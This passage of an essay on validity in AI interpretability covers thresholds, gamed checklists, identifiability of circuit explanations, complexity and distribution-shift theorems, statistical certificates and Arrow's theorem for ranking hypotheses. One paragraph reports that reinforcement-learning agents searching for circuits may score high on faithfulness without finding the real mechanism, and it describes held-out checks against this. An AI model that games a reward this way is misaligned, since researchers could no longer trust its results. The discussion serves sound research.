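Thresholds make verdicts look more objective than they are. On its pharmacology page, Mechanistic Validity describes an intervention with a selectivity index below 10 as not selective, and calls such thresholds "conventions, not laws". In its *D — How to Choose an Instrument*, a ratio of 2 is enough, so a circuit with a ratio of 5 would fail on the first page and pass on the second. The threshold for strong agreement between circuits also varies, with an overlap of 0.6 required on one page and 0.5 on another.

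Researchers have better ways to set a threshold than choosing an arbitrary score. They can use statistical tests with a stated risk of error, as Shi and colleagues did for six published circuits. They still have to choose an acceptable risk, but it means the same thing for every circuit. They could also calibrate a threshold on artificial networks with known circuits, picking the value that best separates right answers from wrong ones, although that value may not suit ordinary networks.

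Once publication or approval depends on a checklist, people will have a reason to tailor their work to it. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* page claims that the framework cannot be gamed, because more evidence of one type never makes up for missing evidence of another. But researchers can still game it in other ways. They can test selectivity against arithmetic, which has little in common with tracking names, instead of against subject–verb agreement. They can also report only the ablation method that gives 87% and omit those that give less than 50%. Lin and Liu expect some researchers to meet the standard they propose with boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for assumptions with real consequences.

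*MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train AI agents to search for circuits, so the agents may find circuits that earn a high faithfulness score without reflecting the real mechanism. The paper therefore adds three checks that were not part of the reward. A genuine circuit should contain the components people had already identified, removing it should destroy the behaviour, and a random set of connections of the same size should not work as well. The first check is available only for behaviours that people have already explained, and it inherits any mistakes in their explanations. Keeping some tests out of the search is still a sound precaution, for the same reason that researchers hold out data.

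### The objection from usefulness

A hypothesis could pass every item on a checklist and still be useless. The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper, whom Lan and colleagues cite for the view that interpretability needs the rigour of engineering, objects that rigorous tests may select such hypotheses. The GPT-2 circuit is an obvious candidate, because the model already performs the task well, so more certainty about the circuit's 26 heads would not repair anything. If an explanation is meant to help people fix or control a model, it seems natural to test whether it does.

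Lee and colleagues describe concept bottleneck models that assess arthritis of the knee from X-rays. When experts corrected the concepts that a model had inferred, its performance improved significantly. This is direct evidence that the concepts are useful, which no validity checklist could have provided. But experts had to choose the concepts in advance, and these don't transfer easily to other tasks.

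A tool can work even if the explanation it was based on is wrong. Researchers who believed that language models store facts in particular layers developed a way to edit facts by changing the weights there. Mechanistic Validity rates the editing as a strong intervention but the evidence that the facts are located in those layers as weak. Inferring the location of the facts from the success of the editing would therefore go beyond the evidence.

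*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, argues that when a field judges itself by usefulness, an improved metric tends to become the only visible form of progress, and researchers stop asking what they learned about the model. Methods that look inside a model cost more than methods that use only its outputs, yet they have to beat the cheaper methods on the same task. Research that improves understanding without beating them may then disappear. This is a reason to protect some basic research, but it gives a developer no reason to choose a costlier method that works no better.

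Some practical uses require more rigour than any of these checklists provides. *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability* gives the example of a guarantee that a pathway in the model cannot bypass a safeguard unless a certain internal condition holds. This claim covers every input within a stated range, so testing a sample of prompts cannot establish it, and the essay argues for mathematical verification instead. An explanation must be rigorous to be useful to someone who needs such a guarantee.

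How much validity an explanation needs therefore depends on what people will do with it. A developer who wants to stop a model from inserting tables can test the edited model directly, so it hardly matters if the theory behind the edit is wrong. The theory does need to be right if the developer relies on it to predict how the model will respond to untested prompts.

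## How far an ideal hypothesis can be defined

An ideal hypothesis would be the best one for every use. Several theorems and philosophical arguments limit how far anyone can define such an ideal. They all depend on assumptions, and most leave more room for good explanations than their headline conclusions suggest.

### Several explanations can pass every test

Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would single out one set of values for its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to explanations in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. An explanation is identifiable in their sense if it is the only one that passes a given set of tests.

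The researchers used networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler operations in several ways. It might compute whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1, and output 1 if both conditions hold. Or it might compute "first but not second" and "second but not first", and output 1 if either holds. A full explanation has to specify which operations the network uses and which neurons perform them.

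Méloux and colleagues searched in two directions:

- Starting from the network, they listed circuits, ran each one with everything else removed, and kept the 85 that always gave the right answer. They then labelled the neurons with logical operations that fitted their activations. Each circuit allowed 536 consistent sets of labels on average, which makes about 45,500 explanations.
- Starting from an algorithm, they took two ways of building XOR and looked for groups of neurons that responded correctly to every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

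One set of activations can fit several labels. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If anything above 0.2 counts as "on", the neuron computes whether at least one input is 1, but if the cut-off is 0.6, it computes whether both are. Both labels pass as long as the later neurons fit either reading.

Adding neurons made the problem worse. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network on up to four logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Each of these works with the earlier layers left intact, so the whole network has at least as many.

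These counts do not mean that one tiny network has 45,500 mechanisms. The first search tested only whether a circuit works alone, so it accepted circuits that leave out a redundant pathway, which Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion would reject. Some of the circuits may also be parts of one mechanism, as Makou and colleagues found in language models. The second search is harder to dismiss because it used causal tests and still supported two different algorithms in the same network. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either.

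One pragmatic reply is that users don't need to choose between two explanations that predict a model equally well and give people the same control over it. Méloux and colleagues compare this with physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. The reply is convincing as long as people use the explanations only where they are known to agree, but it fails where they disagree, as with the neuron that may detect either doctors or men.

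Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network's behaviour has one ideal explanation, which is the network's own computations over its learned representations. They consider a proposed explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at every layer. This standard is stricter than requiring only that the outputs match, but it does not guarantee a single best short explanation, because one simplified account may match the early layers better and another the late ones.

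### What simplification costs

Any explanation that people can read is much shorter than the model. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, states the cost of this as a theorem. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Let f be the model and g an explanation that predicts an output for every input. The complexity gap theorem is:

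If K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x.

Here c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The proof is by contradiction. If g agreed with f on every input, the short program for g would also compute f, but we assumed that f needs a long program.

The theorem guarantees only that there is at least one error, possibly on an input nobody will ever enter. It also measures the model by the shortest program with the same outputs, which can be far shorter than a list of the model's weights. The networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects have many weights, but a few lines of code give the right answer to all 14,400 possible inputs. An explanation of what those networks output can therefore be both short and exact.

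The theorem applies to explanations that are meant to stand in for the whole model. Many hypotheses are narrower, so it does not apply to them. For example, "The preview version uses more tables than the stable version" does not predict every reply, so it can be completely true despite being a few words long.

The length of a hypothesis also depends on the language it is written in, as the earlier comparison of rules about tables showed. Rao proves that switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of any shortest program by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them.

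Rao is right that the constant hardly matters for a function that needs millions of bits, but hypotheses for human readers are much shorter. If two of them take 300 and 350 bits in one language and the constant is 1,000 bits, the theorem allows either to be shorter in the other language. Someone could also design a language with a one-symbol name for a favourite hypothesis. "The simplest hypothesis" therefore has no definite meaning until the researchers name the language, preferably one they did not design for the purpose.

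### When the inputs change

An error on rare inputs becomes serious if those inputs become common. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a theorem about this. It compares an explanation with a reference model, which here can be the AI model itself, and makes two assumptions. On the usual inputs, the average losses of the two differ by at most ε. But there is some region of inputs where the explanation's loss is higher by at least δ on average. If a fraction λ of the new inputs comes from that region and the rest from the usual mix, then

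Extra loss on the new inputs ≥ λδ − ε

Suppose a rule predicts whether replies will contain a table, and the loss is its error rate. The rule is wrong on at most 1% of ordinary prompts, but it is wrong half of the time when users want a short answer. If such users write 10% of the new prompts, the error rate rises by at least 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

Li concludes that no single simplified explanation stays valid under every change of inputs, and that a small shift is enough to expose the error. The size of the shift needed depends on how much error would matter. In the same example, guaranteeing 20 points of extra error would require a λ of (0.20 + 0.01) ÷ 0.5 = 42%, a large change in who is using the model.

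The theorem also assumes that a region of systematic error exists. The complexity gap theorem gives only one wrong input, and if that input never occurs in the usual mix of inputs, Li's construction cannot make it more frequent. Li proposes combining explanations that are about equally accurate. This may well improve predictions, but the combined explanation is still a simplification, and the theorem applies to it too if it has its own region of systematic error. Researchers can do more by searching for such regions and listing them as limits on the hypothesis.

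Some explanations make a narrower claim, covering only one decision about one person. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, examine when such explanations reveal anything about a model. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application. An outsider who knows only this decision can rule out every function that would have accepted the applicant. An explanation may rule out more. Günther and colleagues call it informative only if it leaves a less complex set of functions than the decision alone did. They measure complexity by how well the functions in the set can fit random labels.

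By this standard, several popular methods fail when the outsider knows little about the model. A gradient explanation shows how quickly the score would rise with each input, such as income, at the applicant's exact values. Many smooth functions share that score and those slopes but give quite different scores to an applicant who earns slightly more. A counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have been accepted with £2,000 more income", fails in the same way. SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs, also fails this way if the outsider knows only that the model is a decision tree.

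Extra guarantees can make the explanations informative. Gradients are informative if the model's slopes and curvature are known to be small, counterfactuals if its output cannot change too fast, and SHAP if the model is a shallow tree. A developer could also state that an explanation holds for everyone within a certain distance of the applicant.

Günther and colleagues call local explanations without such guarantees meaningless, but their definition does not support a claim that strong. The counterfactual still shows what the model would do with one other application, and that may be all the applicant wants to know. Their result matters much more to an auditor who wants to know how the bank treats people in general. The analysis covers tables of data and explanations of single outputs, so it does not apply directly to hypotheses about circuits.

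### What a finite experiment can settle

In a language model, nobody can list every candidate explanation or test every prompt. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out which claims a limited number of experiments can establish. Their certificate is a procedure that may assert a claim at any time, but has at most a probability α of ever asserting it if it is false. The cost depends on D*, the average evidence that each trial provides against the closest alternative in which the claim is false, assuming the best choice of experiments:

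Average number of trials ≥ ln(1/α) ÷ D*

If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. He and colleagues built two small networks whose outputs, at a fixed delay after the input, have identical probabilities. One contains feedback loops and the other is a simple chain. Testing inputs and outputs at that delay cannot tell them apart, but recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

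In language models, He and colleagues copied the outputs of a few attention heads at the last token from one prompt into another prompt with a different answer. The heads suffice if the model then prefers the copied answer in more than, say, 90% of trials. The number of trials needed to certify this depends on how far the heads' success rate exceeds the threshold. With α at 5%, the formula gives at least about 290 trials for heads that succeed 94% of the time, and about 5,200 for heads that succeed 91%.

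Showing that three heads suffice requires finding only one set of three that passes, whereas showing that no smaller set suffices requires evidence against every single head and every pair. He and colleagues tested both kinds of claim on seven models with up to 7.6 billion weights.

| Claim | What the experiment has to show | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| A set of at most k heads suffices | One set passes | 32 to 45,000 |
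| No single head suffices | Every head fails | About 1,000 |
| No pair suffices | Each of 56,280 to 165,600 pairs fails | 100,000 to 300,000 |

They certified 220 of 223 claims of the first kind and all 118 claims that no smaller set was enough. For six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the two kinds of claim together determined the exact number of heads needed. Three models from one family named countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but one needed exactly two heads and the others exactly three.

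The number of interventions needed to rule out smaller circuits grows very quickly with the circuits' size. Ruling out pairs took about two interventions per pair. A model with 336 heads has 6.3 million sets of three, so ruling them out at the same rate would take more than 12 million interventions. GPT-2 Small has more than 10²⁷ sets of 25 heads, so nobody could prove by testing each set that a circuit of 26 heads is the smallest possible.

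Even an exact number of heads gives little information about the mechanism. GPT-2 Small needs only three heads for the indirect-object task by He and colleagues' measure. This does not contradict the 26-head hypothesis, because the three heads can carry the results of earlier steps, as in Asiaee's test of three name movers. The number also depends on the threshold. Copies of the GPT-2 design that differed only in their random starting weights all needed two heads at a threshold of 90%, but some needed three at 95%.

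Researchers often skip the certificate and instead test many sets of heads on one batch of prompts, then report a set that passes. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this shortcut accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certificate accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 audits.

### Why the smallest explanation is hard to find

Finding a good hypothesis can be harder than testing it. Méloux and colleagues cite Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) as showing that listing all the circuits in a complex model is computationally intractable. A network with only 1,000 connections has about 10³⁰¹ possible subsets of connections. Practical methods score components one at a time, so they can miss components that matter only in combination.

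Researchers have studied in more detail the related problem of finding the inputs that settle a model's decision. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) describes earlier proofs that finding the smallest such set for one decision is NP-hard even for decision trees, and harder still for neural networks. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

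The problem becomes easier with two changes. One is to ask which inputs settle the model's decisions on average over a fixed dataset, instead of for one person. The other is to accept a set from which no input can be dropped, even if a smaller set exists. Bassan and colleagues prove that a fast method then works for any model. Knowing one more input never lowers the average certainty about the decision, so a program can drop inputs one by one until any further removal would make the explanation fail.

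Adding a component to a circuit can lower its score, as happens with GPT-2's negative name movers, so a program that removes components one by one may stop at a circuit much larger than the smallest. Hardness proofs show that no known method is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit quickly in every network, but they concern the worst case, and the circuit for a particular task may still be easy to find.

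### Combining the criteria into one ranking

Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists can agree on the criteria for a good theory and still disagree about which theory is best, because they give the criteria different weights. On this view there are many acceptable ways to combine the criteria, but Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, raises the more worrying possibility that there is no acceptable way to combine them.

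Okasha treats each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories, and applies a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. For hypotheses about AI models, Arrow's four conditions become:

- The rule produces an overall ranking whatever the rankings on the separate criteria are.
- If one hypothesis ranks above another on every criterion, it also ranks above it overall.
- No single criterion always overrides the rest.
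- The overall order of two hypotheses depends only on how those two compare on each criterion, not on where a third hypothesis stands.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting shows what can go wrong. Suppose researchers rank hypotheses A, B and C on three criteria:

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on causal tests | A | B | C |
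| Understandability | B | C | A |
| Transferability | C | A | B |

Hypothesis A might beat hypothesis B on causal tests and transferability, while B beats hypothesis C on causal tests and understandability, and C beats A on understandability and transferability. Each hypothesis would then lose to another on two of the three criteria, so none would be the best.

Awarding 2 points for first place and 1 for second avoids the circle, since all three hypotheses get 3 points. But it breaks the fourth condition. Suppose two criteria give the order A, B, C and the third gives B, C, A. A and B then tie on 4 points. If new evidence moves A above C on the third criterion, A leads B by 5 points to 4, even though the order of A and B hasn't changed on any criterion.

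Someone could instead give up the third condition by ranking hypotheses on accuracy alone and using the other criteria only to break ties. Okasha objects that real data contain noise, so the theory that fits the data best has often fitted the noise too. A lookup table of a model's past replies would rank first under this rule but would be useless for predicting replies to new prompts.

Michael Morreau rejects the first condition. He argues that some criteria are rigid, as Okasha (2015) summarises in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*. If one theory is simpler than another, no discovery could have made it more complex, so it is unreasonable to demand a rule that handles every imaginable ranking. The length of a hypothesis in a fixed language is rigid in this sense, but test scores and transferability depend on how experiments turn out. Even if length always ranks the hypotheses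 A, B, C, the other two criteria could still rank them B, C, A and C, A, B. Morreau's argument may therefore leave some acceptable rule possible, but it does not rescue majority voting.

Okasha's preferred way around Arrow's theorem comes from the economist Amartya Sen. The theorem assumes that a rule for choosing between theories uses only each criterion's ranking of them. If the rule can also use scores that are comparable across criteria, acceptable rules exist. Bayesian reasoning is one example, since it multiplies a theory's prior probability by the probability that the theory gives to the data. The total number of bits, which was used earlier to compare rules about tables, is the same calculation in logarithms.

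Stegenga (2015), in a reply also titled *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argues that such scores are rarely available. Statisticians can count the adjustable numbers in a formula, but no count would have shown whether the hypothesis that genes are made of protein was simpler than the one that they are made of DNA. Okasha agrees that scores avoid Arrow's result only in some cases, but adds that the criteria need not share a unit. If each criterion is measured on a scale with a true zero and no negative values, percentage changes can be compared across criteria, which is enough to avoid the result.

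Several criteria for hypotheses about AI models give scores suitable for multiplying, such as the share of predictions that readers get right. Others, such as loss recovered, are unsuitable because they can fall below zero. Multiplying suitable scores gives a ranking that doesn't depend on their units. Suppose hypothesis A scores 0.9 on a causal test and 0.3 on understandability, and B scores 0.6 and 0.5. The products are 0.27 and 0.30, so B ranks higher. Researchers who give the causal test more weight might square its score, and then A ranks higher, with 0.243 to B's 0.18. Both rules are acceptable, which is again Kuhn's problem of too many rules.

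Another proposal for avoiding the impossibility replaces numbers with grades. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* suggests judging theories in shared terms, and Boyer Kassem's working paper *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (2026) continues the debate. For AI models, shared grades would help only if "strong" meant the same for transferability as for understandability. The ratings in Mechanistic Validity's case study of the GPT-2 circuit do not meet this condition.

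### Which question, and whose concepts

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the context determines what the question is. The question has a topic, a set of alternatives that the speaker contrasts with the topic, and a standard for what counts as a relevant answer.

Suppose the preview version of Gemini answered a prompt with a table. If someone asks why it used a table rather than a paragraph, the relevant answer may be that the user was comparing three phones. If they ask why the preview version used a table when the stable version did not, the answer has to identify a difference between the versions. A developer might want to know about a change in the training data, while an interpretability researcher might want to know which attention heads were involved. All of these answers can be true,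 but none is the best answer to every question.

The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon argued in 1987 that, without limits on what counts as relevant, almost any truth could explain any other. This is less of a problem for hypotheses about AI models, because they have to concern what the model does or computes.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi reach a similar conclusion about mechanistic explanations. They argue that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's existing concepts and expectations, which determine what is easy to understand. It also depends on the interpreter's aim, since someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept less detail than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour. They cite Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that people also have to choose how to measure precision. For example,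 a hypothesis that is right for 99% of prompts and always wrong for the other 1% is precise on average but can't be used to guarantee the model's behaviour.

There may also be no hypothesis that is both faithful and understandable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a model's concept alien if it affects the model's behaviour but people could never grasp it. They conjecture that, given enough time and good tools, people can understand all of how AI models behave, or at least most of what matters. They offer no argument for this and invite others to prove or refute it. If the conjecture is false, some models will have no ideal explanation for a human audience.

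### A conditional definition

These obstacles rule out a hypothesis that is best for everyone, but they allow a more modest definition. One hypothesis dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. An ideal hypothesis is then any member of the set of undominated hypotheses for a declared audience, purpose, range of inputs and tolerated error. Researchers can find this set as follows:

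1. Declare those four things, along with the criteria and how to score them. For mechanistic hypotheses, also declare the interventions.
2. List the candidate hypotheses.
3. Discard every candidate whose error exceeds the tolerance.
4. Score the rest on each criterion.
5. Discard every candidate that another one dominates.

Suppose the audience is a support team that wants to predict when the preview version will use a table. The inputs are requests for comparisons, and the team tolerates an error of 15%. The scores below are invented.

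| Hypothesis | Error when applied exactly | Team's correct predictions | Kinds of prompt on which it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| It uses a table to compare three or more things | 10% | 85% | 7 of 10 |
| The same rule with a list of exceptions | 2% | 75% | 6 of 10 |
| The first rule in technical language | 10% | 60% | 7 of 10 |
| It uses a table for every comparison | 35% | 65% | 9 of 10 |

The last hypothesis exceeds the tolerated error. The technical version is no better than the plain rule on any criterion and is harder to use. That leaves the plain rule, which suits people who predict from memory, and the rule with exceptions, which suits a program that can apply it exactly. If the team tolerated an error of at most 5%, only the rule with exceptions would remain.

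This definition avoids Arrow's theorem because it does not rank every pair. It relies on the least disputed of his conditions, that a hypothesis which is better on every criterion is better overall. It also needs no weights. However, it may eliminate very few hypotheses. In the example with three criteria and a circular majority, A, B and C are all undominated. Adding criteria usually makes the undominated set larger, so a long checklist can eliminate almost no candidates.

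The scores come from experiments, so small differences between them may be due to chance. Researchers should discard a hypothesis as dominated only when the differences that count against it are larger than the margin of error. The set is also provisional, because someone may later propose a better hypothesis. If no hypothesis meets the tolerance, the set is empty, and researchers have to tolerate more error, narrow the range of inputs or accept a longer explanation.

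When several hypotheses tie on every declared criterion, as might happen with many of the explanations of the XOR network, researchers should report all of them. They can then look for an intervention for which the hypotheses predict different results.
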